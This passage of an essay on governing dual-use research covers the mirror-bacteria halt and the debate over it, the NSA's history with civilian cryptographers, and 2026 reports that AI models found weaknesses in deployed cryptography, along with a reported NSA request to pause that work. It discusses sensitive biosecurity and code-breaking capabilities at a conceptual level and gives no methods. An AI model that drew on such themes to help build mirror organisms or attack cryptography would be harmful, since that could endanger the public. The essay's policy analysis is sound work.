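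*Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2026) offers another explanation for the deadlock, which is that weighing risks against benefits is a question of values. Imperiale and Casadevall both served on the original advisory board, where they watched informed, well-meaning people fail to agree. Values do seem to determine how much danger someone will accept for knowledge that may never be useful, but they do not explain the whole dispute. Lipsitch and his critics also disagreed about what the infection data showed, and clearer terms might have prevented much of the quarrel between Paul and Fauci.

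Imperiale and Casadevall do not expect to remove the disagreement. They propose three questions for anyone planning an experiment that could cause serious harm:

- Does it address a medical or scientific problem that people need to solve to protect humanity from a significant threat?
- Have people with suitable expertise carefully discussed and evaluated its benefits and risks?
- Can the researchers minimise the risks?

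The H5N1 experiments did well on the first question, since the threat was real and health agencies had asked for research on it. They did worse on the second, because wide discussion began only after the researchers had made the viruses. The answer to the third depends on the disputed estimates, and the framework does not specify how small a risk has to be. The framework is mainly useful for making people discuss an experiment before anyone does it, as biologists are now doing with mirror organisms.

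## Mirror bacteria: researchers who proposed a project, then asked for a halt

In 2019 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) paid a group of scientists to take the first steps towards a mirror cell, a cell built from mirror images of the molecules of ordinary life. In December 2024 some of them joined a larger group that asked everyone not to make mirror bacteria. They now feared such bacteria could spread through the environment and infect people, animals and plants whose defences would not recognise them.

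Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and the researchers who warned against making one thought it might become possible in ten to thirty years. The biologists who paused recombinant DNA and influenza research already knew how to do the experiments they stopped. Researchers give up less by halting this early, but they have less evidence for judging whether they should. They also have to decide how much of the research that might lead towards a mirror bacterium should stop too.

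Many molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand, a property called chirality. Life on Earth mostly uses one form of each. For example, the sugars in DNA are right-handed and the amino acids in proteins are left-handed. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form throughout. Its own parts would fit together as they do in an ordinary bacterium, but the immune receptors, enzymes and viruses of other organisms might not fit it.

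### A project that looked safe

Chemists had pointed out the danger long before the grant. When a team reported the first mirror-image protein in 1992, researchers at Purdue University warned briefly in *Science* that a mirror organism escaping from a laboratory would be immune to attack by normal life. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) reports that synthetic biologists did not seriously weigh the threat at the time because a whole organism seemed far beyond a single protein.

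Some biologists expected mirror organisms to be unusually safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts how Ed Regis and George Church, in their book *Regenesis*, imagined a separate industrial biology that would neither affect the rest of life nor catch infections from it. Rigouts and Becker (2026), in *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria*, describe a similar hope that mirror organisms could serve as a testing ground for risky ideas. This reasoning left out the harm an organism can do simply by growing, which is easier if nothing can eat or infect it. Church later changed his mind, and the National Academies' *Mirror life* (2025), a set of slides about the warning, lists him among its authors.

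The NSF took up the idea at a workshop in northern Virginia in February 2019, where about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists spent four days looking for ambitious projects for the agency to fund. The NSF used such "Ideas Labs" to bring together people who rarely worked with one another, with facilitators to push their ideas further (Osowski, 2019, *Unlikely gathering of scientists generates extraordinary research team*). Such workshops supported a $36 million programme on synthetic cells and on epigenetics, the study of how cells switch genes on and off.

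John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute in California, recalled that everybody at the workshop thought mirror bacteria were "cool". The participants hoped to learn how to design cells and perhaps how life began. They also wanted microbes that could make mirror-image drugs, which the immune system tends not to attack. Immunologists later worried that the immune system might not attack mirror bacteria either.

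The resulting grant began that September. Grantome's copy of the award record lists $2,814,014 to the University of California San Diego over four years. The university's announcement, *Researchers 'Handed' $4M to Boot-Up Mirror Cell Synthesis* (Dillon, 2019), gives $4 million for a project that also involved Yale and three other institutions. Neither source explains the difference, though the larger figure may include money that went directly to the partners. One partner was Kate Adamala's laboratory at the University of Minnesota. Its part of the work, listed as the University of Minnesota's *Collaborative Research*, ended in August 2024.

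The scientists planned to look for gaps in the rules on synthetic cells and to propose ways to weigh the risks and rewards of mirror life, and a sociologist was to lead a bioethics panel. But an ethics panel can only weigh the dangers it is told about, and the argument that changed researchers' minds came from outside the project and depended mostly on immunology and ecology.

Ornes reports that the National Natural Science Foundation of China and Germany's research ministry also funded major projects in mirror biology. An American decision to stop would therefore not have ended the work.

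### Specialists from other fields

Staff at Open Philanthropy had been collecting material on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016, and one of them suggested looking into mirror life. In 2019, Open Philanthropy began funding biosecurity research by Kevin Esvelt, who had urged biologists to review hazardous experiments before starting them. The scientists at that year's NSF workshop did not know about any of this.

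The more Esvelt read about how microbes grow, what eats them and how immune systems detect them, the more worried he became. He was not an expert in all these subjects, so in February 2022 he described his concerns to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist and infectious disease specialist, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman could not reassure him, and consulted ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists. They could not find a flaw either, and each found some part of the argument new.

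Glass thinks the field overlooked the problem because chemists did not know how far biologists had come in building synthetic cells, and biologists did not know how large the chemists' mirror molecules had become. The 2019 workshop also had no specialists in immunology or infectious disease.

When Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, heard about mirror life in 2024, he was not concerned at first, because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He then considered the earlier stages of infection. The cells that first detect and seize an invader use receptors that are themselves chiral, so they might not recognise mirror bacteria, and the body might never make useful antibodies.

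From late 2023, Relman and the chemist Jack Szostak worked with a growing group that asked experts to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence. Adamala, who shared the NSF grant, took part and became convinced of the danger over several months. She later said she was embarrassed that somebody else had raised the risks first. Glass changed his mind in early 2024, after Relman and James Wagstaff of Open Philanthropy visited him to discuss the arguments. He felt ill when he realised that his work of the past twenty years might contribute to a catastrophe.

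The inquiry tested the argument better than a meeting of people who already agreed would have. Adamala and Glass had strong reasons to hope the argument was wrong, and they knew the technology well enough to look for mistakes. But the people who started the inquiry were already worried, and they chose many of those they consulted. Experts who reason from the same facts about chirality can also make the same mistake. The argument survived serious criticism, but nobody could check its conclusion by experiment.

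### A public warning

The article in *Science* and a 299-page technical report appeared on 12 December 2024. The Sainsbury Laboratory's *TSL Scientists Advise on Plant Risks of "Mirror Bacteria"* gives the number of authors as 38. They came from ten countries, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, and included specialists in plant disease, evolution and ecology.

They argued that scientists could probably make a mirror bacterium eventually, because overcoming the remaining obstacles did not depend on an uncertain breakthrough. Such a bacterium might escape many of the defences of people, animals and plants, and few viruses or microbial predators would keep its numbers down. Medicines and other countermeasures were possible but would probably not prevent widespread harm. A living mirror organism also offered little practical benefit, since chemists can make useful mirror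 molecules without one.

The last point makes the case against mirror bacteria easier to accept than the case against enhanced influenza viruses, whose makers said the research would help prevent a pandemic. Imperiale and Casadevall have proposed judging mirror biology by their three questions about risky experiments. Creating a mirror bacterium is hard to justify on the first question, because nobody has named a serious threat to humanity that only a mirror bacterium could remove.

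The authors asked researchers not to try to create mirror bacteria and funders not to pay for such attempts. Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports that they wanted the halt to last unless evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers. This condition for resuming work puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to go ahead, but it does not include a date, a threshold for sufficient evidence or a named judge.

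The condition may also be impossible to meet. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* (MacKenzie, Black and Pal, 2026) quotes the notes of an expert meeting on mirror life held by the UK Government Office for Science in January 2025: "We won't understand many risks associated with mirror life unless it comes into being". Researchers can study how immune cells respond to mirror molecules without making anything alive. Reassuring results would weaken the case for a halt but still leave doubt about a whole organism.

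The authors made the danger public, although they believed that someone could use mirror bacteria as a weapon. One of them, the Stanford immunologist Mark Davis, told Stanford University (2024) that scientists might be able to make mirror organisms in 10 or 20 years, so this was a good time to agree not to. His colleague Drew Endy estimated that an attempt would cost about $500 million and noted that nobody had yet organised one. James Smith, who leads a non-profit that the authors helped set up, put the cost at $500 million to $1 billion in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

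At that price, the NSF grant would have covered less than 1% of the work. Very few people could have misused the warning soon, and the ordinary chemists and biologists who might unintentionally bring mirror bacteria closer needed to hear it. Michael Kay of the University of Utah, who works on mirror-image drugs, told Salon (2025) that the enabling technologies were already in development and that somebody would inevitably make mirror bacteria unless people consciously decided to regulate them. Keeping the warning secret would not have hidden the idea, which had been in print since 1992.

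Publishing the warning still risked drawing attention to mirror bacteria as a weapon. A government with a billion dollars to spend could read it as advice, and the cost of making such a weapon may fall. The researchers briefed officials beforehand so that the warning would be less of a surprise. Relman spoke to the White House and to American defence and intelligence officials, and others briefed the United Nations and the British and Singaporean governments. They reached the Chinese government only indirectly. On balance, publishing seems right, because a secret warning could not have changed the plans of researchers and funders around the world.

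### Who agreed to stop

The request soon gained official support, most of it in the form of advice.

| Date | Response |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Scientists and policy specialists discuss the risks at the Institut Pasteur in Paris |
| September 2025 | Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety endorses the authors' recommendations |
| September 2025 | Researchers hold a technical workshop in Manchester |
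| 2025 | UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee raises the risks in a report on synthetic biology |
| February 2026 | The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and the American Nuclear Threat Initiative call for international frameworks |
| March 2026 | The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board warns that the ability to make mirror life is growing |

Ornes reports that UNESCO has also recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. Neither this recommendation nor the German commission's statement binds laboratories in other countries. The joint Chinese and American statement may matter more than its status suggests, because laboratories in both countries work on mirror molecules and the two governments have few other agreed positions on biotechnology.

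Much of the discussion had the same sponsor. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, the non-profit that Smith leads, arranged the Paris and Manchester meetings and planned another at the National University of Singapore, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The US National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) discloses that the fund also paid for a workshop there. The fund's backers include Open Philanthropy, which had funded the first inquiry into the danger. A sponsor can choose which risk invited scientists spend two days discussing, though not what they conclude. The German commission and the UN board are therefore better evidence of independent agreement than the number of conferences.

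The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes a meeting in Washington in October 2025 where more than 125 people discussed how safety rules and public dialogue could develop alongside the science. They did not debate whether the work should ever happen. The Dialogues Fund and a grant from the US National Institutes of Health helped to pay for this meeting as well.

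The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which also supports the Dialogues Fund, announced that it would not finance research leading to a mirror microbe. Ornes describes it as one of several large foundations to do so. Refusing funding works unusually well against a project that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, because few organisations could pay for it, but it will work less well if the cost falls. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has asked forecasters whether any major international private funder will adopt a specific policy on mirror biology by the end of 2030, which suggests that formal policies are not yet routine.

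The National Science Foundation (NSF) once supported a project to build mirror cells. It is now funding research at the University of New Mexico, through a $400,000 award, on how mirror and ordinary genetic molecules interact, partly to understand the threat from mirror life.

The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that those who issued the warning do not believe anyone is now trying to create mirror bacteria. Nobody has publicly contradicted them, but the December 2024 request for a halt was also easy to follow. The San Diego award had ended in August 2023 and Minnesota's share a year later, so the request interrupted neither. Adamala and others gave up a long-term ambition, whereas virologists affected by the American funding pauses had to stop experiments in progress.

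Checking compliance would be harder if someone did try to make mirror life. According to the notes of the British meeting, current surveillance methods would miss it because they detect only natural chirality. MacKenzie and colleagues propose using fluorescent dyes that attach to DNA and emit light whose twist depends on the DNA's handedness. In principle, an inspector could then test a swab from a laboratory. Researchers could develop the method safely on a left-handed form of DNA that occurs in nature. It is still a proposal from researchers who work on this kind of instrument, and it would help only if inspectors knew where to look.

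### Doubts about the danger

The sceptics disagree with the warning for different reasons. Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, does not expect mirror organisms soon and is unsure they would be a threat. He told Ornes that among possible harms to the human race, "this is about position 382 on my list". He objects mainly to treating mirror life as an emergency, but he still wants research and discussion to continue because too much is unknown for anyone to assess the risk properly.

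Another critic, quoted in Forking Paths' *We Don't Have to Destroy Ourselves*, compared the warning to "banning the transistor because you’re worried about cybercrime 30 years later". It is indeed hard to foresee what a technology will be good for. But society can recover from cybercrime, and a ban on transistors would have prevented nearly all of modern computing, whereas the researchers want to keep the mirror molecules expected to provide most of the benefits.

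A weaker objection is that mirror bacteria are still a remote prospect. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) quotes one expert who does not take the threat seriously at all because nobody has come close to making such an organism. The researchers who asked for a halt agree that nobody has, but they argue that the goal is easiest to give up before anyone has built a career, a company or a weapons programme on it.

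David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, disputes the biology. He said in BBC Science Focus's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also said that several common antibiotics do not depend on chirality, and that chemists could fairly easily make mirror versions of others. He expects mirror organisms to be far less virulent than existing drug-resistant microbes. Other scientists note that some sugars on the surface of ordinary pathogens occur in both mirror-image forms, and that the immune system recognises both.

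These objections are serious because the whole argument depends on the step they concern. Hand answers that an antibody response comes too late if the body fails to notice the infection first. The animal studies do not settle the matter either way, because an injection of a mirror molecule may not show how the body would respond to a growing mirror bacterium. Antibiotics could help patients, but nobody could treat every infected wild animal and plant. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, is offering grants to study immune responses and find out which antibiotics would work, on condition that nobody makes mirror bacteria or anything close to them.

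Researchers in Japan voiced the most organised dissent. *Mirror life at the crossroads* (Fujiwara, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) reports on two symposia, one held in Tokyo in September 2025 by a society for people who build synthetic cells. The organisers opened the Tokyo symposium by asking whether regulation was necessary at all. Yoshihiro Shimizu of the research institute RIKEN, who had attended the international meetings, said in a video message that restricting a science closes off possibilities nobody can predict. He thought research towards mirror life should go ahead if containment could guarantee safety.

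Wataru Aoki of Osaka University argued that people can easily imagine the risks of a new technology but come to understand its benefits only as it develops. Early decisions will therefore tend to be too cautious. This is a good point about every case in which scientists stop before they have results, but it is weaker here because, as one participant observed, many of the hoped-for benefits might not require full mirror life.

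At the second symposium, Chikara Furusawa, who studies how microbes evolve, gave a reason to doubt the worst case. Mirror bacteria would have no natural predators, but they might find little to eat and could not acquire useful genes from ordinary organisms. If they lacked the ability to make certain complex nutrients, they would probably die out before evolving it. This reassurance applies much less to an organism designed to survive. Some nutrients also have no handedness, so not every mirror bacterium would starve.

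In a survey and discussion at the Tokyo symposium, most attendees saw no problem with creating controllable mirror entities, such as fragile artificial cells, under strict containment, though some wanted tighter regulation. Daisuke Kiga of Waseda University, who defended research on fragile cells, accepted that somebody might later upgrade them. Esvelt regards that possibility as a central danger. The safety of a first version would depend on what everyone who obtained it did with it.

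Fujiwara and colleagues acknowledge that the majority view may reflect who attended the symposium. As might be expected of a society devoted to building cells, most researchers there resisted a "red line" when they imagined it ruling out their own work. Even so, at least one prominent researcher believed we should make mirror life, and many others objected only to some forms of it, which contradicts Smith's statement to Ornes that "no one really believes at this stage that we should make mirror life".

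Participants also feared that rules would outlast the evidence for them, and cited restrictions on genetically modified organisms. The recombinant DNA guidelines are a partial counterexample, since the NIH began to relax them within three years, but it did so after scientists who wanted to do the work urged it to. If few people want to make mirror bacteria, there will be little pressure to lift a mistaken ban.

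Esvelt answers all these doubts by comparing the possible harm with the benefit. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that building a mirror bacterium would kill everyone means an expected loss of about eight million lives, and the benefit of the organism itself looks small beside that. The figures are only illustrative, and a critic can object that such arithmetic would rule out almost anything for which somebody can imagine a catastrophe. At the Tokyo symposium someone recalled the old parody that calls for a ban on water by listing only its hazards, under the name "dihydrogen monoxide". The parody is a poor comparison because the researchers who gave the warning described a specific way the harm could happen, and specialists who tried to refute it could not. That is enough to justify leaving mirror bacteria unmade while researchers study the components, even for someone who doubts the worst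 predictions.

### Which other research should stop?

The researchers wanted most of the surrounding research to continue. In their slides for the National Academies, they recommended continuing work on mirror molecules for medicine and on synthetic cells of ordinary chirality. They also suggested considering rules for "precursor technologies", but did not specify where those rules should begin.

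Sebastian Oehm, who co-authored a later warning and co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, thinks this debate is easier than most about dangerous research. He told BBC Science Focus that mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, and that mirror bacteria are the reverse. The difficulty is deciding where to set a limit between the two. He wants it well short of the organism itself, because "you don’t want to draw the line just before the final bad outcome". If the limit is too close, a small breach is enough to put everyone at risk.

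The most disputed candidate is a mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins in every cell. Adamala and others would stop there, because they think a mirror ribosome would bring researchers too close to making a mirror organism. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, replies that mirror ribosomes might produce medicines more efficiently than chemical methods can. He says mirror life is far beyond present science and people should not confuse it with mirror molecular biology. He would prefer general guidelines for all synthetic molecules and organisms that might harm health.

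Zhu and Oehm both work on products that a strict limit might restrict, but they reach different conclusions, partly because of a disagreement about forecasting. If the gap between a ribosome and an organism is as large as Zhu believes, a ban would sacrifice useful drugs for very little safety, but if Adamala is right, permission would remove the last convenient place to stop. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience would rather nobody made mirror ribosomes, but could accept them if nobody ever put one into a cell. He did not say who could guarantee that. A laboratory can make promises only for itself, and once it publishes a method, more groups can take the next step, as in the unilateralist's curse.

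Fady suggests starting with a global moratorium on research that explicitly aims to advance mirror cells. Almost everyone could accept this, mainly because it would stop very little current work. The groups now working on synthetic ribosomes have other aims, so the moratorium would not restrict them even if their work brought mirror bacteria closer. It would still give funders a clear reason to reject a proposal that openly aims at mirror cells, like the one the NSF accepted in 2019.

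Rules on materials would apply whatever a researcher intended. One suggestion is to let companies sell short pieces of mirror DNA but not pieces approaching a whole genome. Kiga made a similar proposal in Tokyo and called it the most feasible form of regulation, because a scheme for monitoring orders of ordinary genes already exists. A few suppliers are easier to supervise than every laboratory, although a state could make its own material. Koichi Mikami, a social scientist at Keio University, was less hopeful about international rules in general. He said that countries tend to keep biotechnology regulation as soft as possible for economic reasons, and that scientists who call for regulation without considering how to achieve it are also being irresponsible.

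Some of the authors have reached a similar conclusion. They wrote in Think Global Health that "scientific self-restraint is not enough" and that scientists' concerns must become durable policy, because it would be hard to stop a determined person once the technology existed. Other proposals include a ban under the Biological Weapons Convention. In November 2026, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published by the research organisation RAND, still described the policy discussions as emerging. Oehm had warned that summer that researchers were already eroding some of the possible lines before anyone had decided whether to keep them.

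## Cryptography: government requests to researchers, from the 1970s to 2026

In the late 1970s the US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to limit what civilian researchers published about codes. In 2026, according to several news reports, it asked AI companies to pause research on breaking them. The agency has two jobs that often conflict. It intercepts foreign communications, which is easier when other people's codes are weak, and protects American communications, which requires strong codes.

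In 1981, the first dispute led to a voluntary arrangement in which researchers could send the NSA their papers before publishing them. The arrangement had little lasting effect. The second dispute is still open. Anthropic and OpenAI have confirmed that they found weaknesses in widely used cryptography and are withholding their methods. Neither company has announced a pause, and the NSA denies that it is slowing AI.

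### Academics enter a secret field

Until the 1970s nearly everyone who did advanced work on codes did it for a government. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University described how two strangers could agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap. They left open the problem of finding a mathematical operation that is easy to perform but very hard to undo without secret information, which would let people publish one key for encrypting messages and keep another private for reading them. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT found one in 1977. Their system, RSA, relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a large number, and it still protects much of the internet.

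In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society that published papers and held meetings on encryption. He warned that American arms export rules covered technical information on the subject, so an author who published a paper or presented it to foreigners might need a licence. Meyer wrote as a private member, and the NSA said he had acted on his own.

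The letter still had some effect. While lawyers considered the risk, MIT delayed mailing the RSA paper to people who had requested it. At a symposium that October, Hellman presented his students' results for them, because Stanford's lawyers thought the university could defend a professor more easily than a student. The following year, the Justice Department advised the White House that it would be unconstitutional to use the export rules to stop scientists from publishing their ideas on cryptography.

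In April 1978, George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order covering an encryption device he had applied to patent. The order forbade him to publish or discuss the device, and violating it carried a penalty of up to two years in prison. The National Science Foundation had funded the research as unclassified work. Davida and his university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within a few months.

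In 1977 NSA officials also told the National Science Foundation that the law gave their agency control over funding for cryptography. The foundation could find no such law, but it let the NSA comment on proposals. In 1980 the foundation told Adleman that it would not fund part of his latest project because the NSA wanted to fund it instead. He did not want the NSA's money because he feared it would come with control over what he could publish. The NSA hoped to gain influence by funding research, whereas in the disputes over influenza research the government steered by withholding funding.

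### Voluntary prepublication review

Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director in 1977, wanted to see sensitive papers before they were published. At the agency's request, the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a study group in 1980. Its members included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's chief lawyer. The agency preferred a law, but in February 1981 the group recommended voluntary prepublication review, in which authors submit a paper to an outside body for a security check before publishing it.

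The group asked authors to send their manuscripts on cryptography to the NSA. The agency would reply promptly, explain its objections as far as secrecy allowed, and could ask the author to change, delay or withhold the paper. An author who disagreed could appeal to an advisory committee that included people from outside the agency. Nobody had to submit a paper or follow the advice.

Davida was the only member to dissent. He thought the NSA had not shown that open research was harming national security. He expected any restraint to drive good people out of the field, just as banks, companies and private citizens were coming to depend on encryption to protect their data. He also thought restraint would do little to stop foreign governments, which had their own researchers. He argued that the agency should keep its advantage by staying ahead of everyone else.

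Some authors sent in their papers, and the NSA objected to few of them. In 1982 Inman suggested that other sciences consider a similar arrangement. But the NSA saw only what authors chose to send, so its few objections are weak evidence about how much sensitive work was being published.

The scheme faded as the field outgrew it. Cryptographers set up an international association with its own conferences, and many of them worked outside the United States. By 1989 the NSA could not be sure of keeping a paper private even when its author was willing. Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's former students, had designed two fast ciphers at Xerox, and the company sent his paper to the NSA. The agency asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox agreed. But a reviewer passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on an internet discussion group, apparently against Merkle's wishes.

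In the 1970s, the NSA feared that publishing cryptography research would give foreign governments codes the agency could not read and reveal weaknesses in American ones. The public would benefit from the strong codes that worried the agency, and researchers who ignored the NSA's concerns created the systems that later made online banking possible. In 2026, both the agency and the public had reason to fear that those systems would fail.

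### Attacks that Anthropic published

Cryptographers usually want other people to attack their designs. In 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for new digital signature schemes, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. The schemes had to resist quantum computers, because a large one, if anyone builds it, could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main families of public-key systems in use. Post-quantum schemes rely on different mathematical problems, many of which concern lattices, regular grids of points in high-dimensional space.

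One candidate, HAWK, had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had improved the best attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The model found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited. Researchers had expected an attack on the smallest version to take about 2^64 steps, but the new one takes about 2^38, or 67 million times fewer. The larger versions are still impractical to break. However, HAWK's designers would have to double its key size to restore the intended security, and small keys were much of its appeal.

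The other attack was on AES, the standard cipher for encrypting large amounts of data. AES-128 scrambles each block of data in ten rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to see how much security margin the full cipher has. Mythos sped up the best attack on the seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. An attacker would still have to get the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, which would take more than a million billion years at a billion messages a second.

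The model found the second result in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. The attack is too large for anyone to test by running it, whereas Anthropic could demonstrate the attack on HAWK with a program.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, gave advance copies of the paper to the US government and industry partners, and posted the attack to NIST's public mailing list when it released the paper. It also invited outsiders to work on the same subject by publishing, with academics at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin, a set of test problems for measuring how well language models break ciphers. In the same announcement, it asked what researchers should do if a model found a flaw in a system already in use. By December, both Anthropic and OpenAI had found such flaws.

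### What is on record

Much of what followed is known only from people who spoke to journalists anonymously.

| 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| From the summer | AI companies privately report their progress in code-breaking to the government | The companies confirm reporting weaknesses. The timing comes from unnamed sources |
| October and November | The NSA asks for a pause, and research at Anthropic and Google stops | Unnamed sources |
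| 30 November | Anthropic publishes findings on lattices | Published research |
| 2 December | The NSA urges an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography | NSA announcement |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm the weaknesses and restrict access to them | Joint statement |
| 7 December | Reuters reports that the NSA is considering strict rules | Two unnamed sources |
| 8 December | The NSA denies slowing AI | News report of the agency's response |

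The NSA had been open about its general interest in AI models. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August, "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He was speaking about a voluntary government programme for testing AI, in which the NSA has a leading role.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios report without named sources, gives the fullest account of the private conversations. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause.

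On 3 December, the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to halt cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Two people told Reuters that Google had also paused, and that its cryptography research had come to a near standstill in November. One of them said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October (Reuters, carried by The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*).

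The three news organisations agree that the NSA made a request, but they differ on who complied. VandeHei found it unclear whether all the companies had paused, while Reuters' sources said that all three had. The same few officials and employees may have spoken to several reporters, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than three independent reports would be. Anthropic's publication of results on 30 November doesn't contradict the reported pause, because the company could have obtained them before October.

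The existence of a discovery is much better documented. In its announcement of 2 December, the NSA said that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed on the record that the discovery was new and valid, but said it posed no immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

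In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the US government. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had found the weaknesses. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

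The companies wrote that they test their models' code-breaking ability before release, but did not mention a pause. Their statement could describe work in progress or only their usual policy. Three days later the NSA disputed the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). Denying that it is slowing AI would not rule out a request to pause one narrow kind of research, since the companies could stop work on ciphers and keep improving their models in every other way. The most reasonable reading is that some request was made and at least partly followed, but its exact terms are unknown.

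### Coordinated disclosure, and flaws nobody can patch

In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a security flaw tells the people who can fix it, agrees on a deadline with them, and publishes once a fix is ready or the deadline passes. The deadline matters because a company that could keep a flaw secret indefinitely would have little reason to fix it quickly. Anthropic followed this procedure with HAWK, and doing so was easy because nobody was using the scheme yet.

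It also did so with its November results on lattices, which proposed a quantum attack on some of the structures behind post-quantum cryptography. Knodel (2026) reports in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that the company first shared the results privately with several cryptographers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new body of respected specialists, independently assessed the results and found no practical break in the standards in use, because the proposed attack needed more computation than known attacks.

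The procedure worked, but the publicity did not go as planned. *Nature* speculated about a devastating breakthrough on 26 November, and people then noticed that the group had set up a website promising a statement. Because the group existed to handle cryptographic emergencies, they took its existence as a sign of an emergency. Knodel, who praises the group, thinks everyone should have waited for the disclosure, but that is a lot to expect when the rumour concerns the security of people's bank accounts.

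A flaw in a deployed cryptographic algorithm is much harder to fix than a flaw in software. Shevlane and Dafoe found that disclosing software flaws tends to help defenders because a patch can remove the problem. A company that has implemented RSA badly, for example, can correct its program and send out an update. But if RSA itself is weak, every correct program that uses it is weak too, and no single company is responsible for RSA. The remedy is to replace it with a different algorithm that other people have designed, tested and standardised. NIST's effort to replace algorithms that quantum computers could break has taken nearly a decade.

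Both sides of a connection also have to replace the algorithm. A bank that adopts a new one cannot use it with a customer whose device supports only the old one, so it may have to keep accepting the old one for years. Some equipment, such as a payment terminal or a satellite, may have the algorithm built into its hardware. This is why Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes the real measure of readiness as the ability to switch algorithms easily, rather than faith in any particular one.

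Replacement does not protect messages that somebody has already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later, as Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, reports. The mathematician Michele Mosca devised a simple test for this problem in connection with quantum computers. Let *x* be the number of years for which data must stay secret, *y* the years until an organisation finishes replacing its encryption, and *z* the years until an attacker can break the old system. Some of the data is at risk if

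*x* + *y* > *z*.

Suppose a hospital needs three years to replace its encryption and its records must stay secret for twenty. If somebody has copied its traffic, any attack that becomes practical within 23 years will expose some of those records. A pause in research that delays the attack from year five to year seven would still leave the copied records at risk. Only replacing the encryption faster would help, because the hospital would send fewer vulnerable records.

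For a digital signature on a software update, *x* is close to zero, because a forged signature does harm only while devices still accept the old scheme. The same delay could be decisive here. An organisation that needs six years to replace its signatures would be exposed for a year if the attack arrived in year five, but not if it arrived in year seven. A pause therefore helps most with signatures and short-lived secrets, and only if organisations use the time to switch schemes. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have brought forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027.

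Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that he had been briefed. He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. He gave no details of the mathematics, but even the bare warning is an idea hazard, because attackers can learn from it where to look. The NSA could hardly avoid this hazard, since nobody will pay to replace a system without being told which one.

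### Does slowing the research help?

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, makes the best-known case against a slowdown in her Fortune article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, and accepts that researchers may have to withhold a discovery for a time while others prepare. But she distinguishes caution about disclosing results from slowing down the research that produces them.

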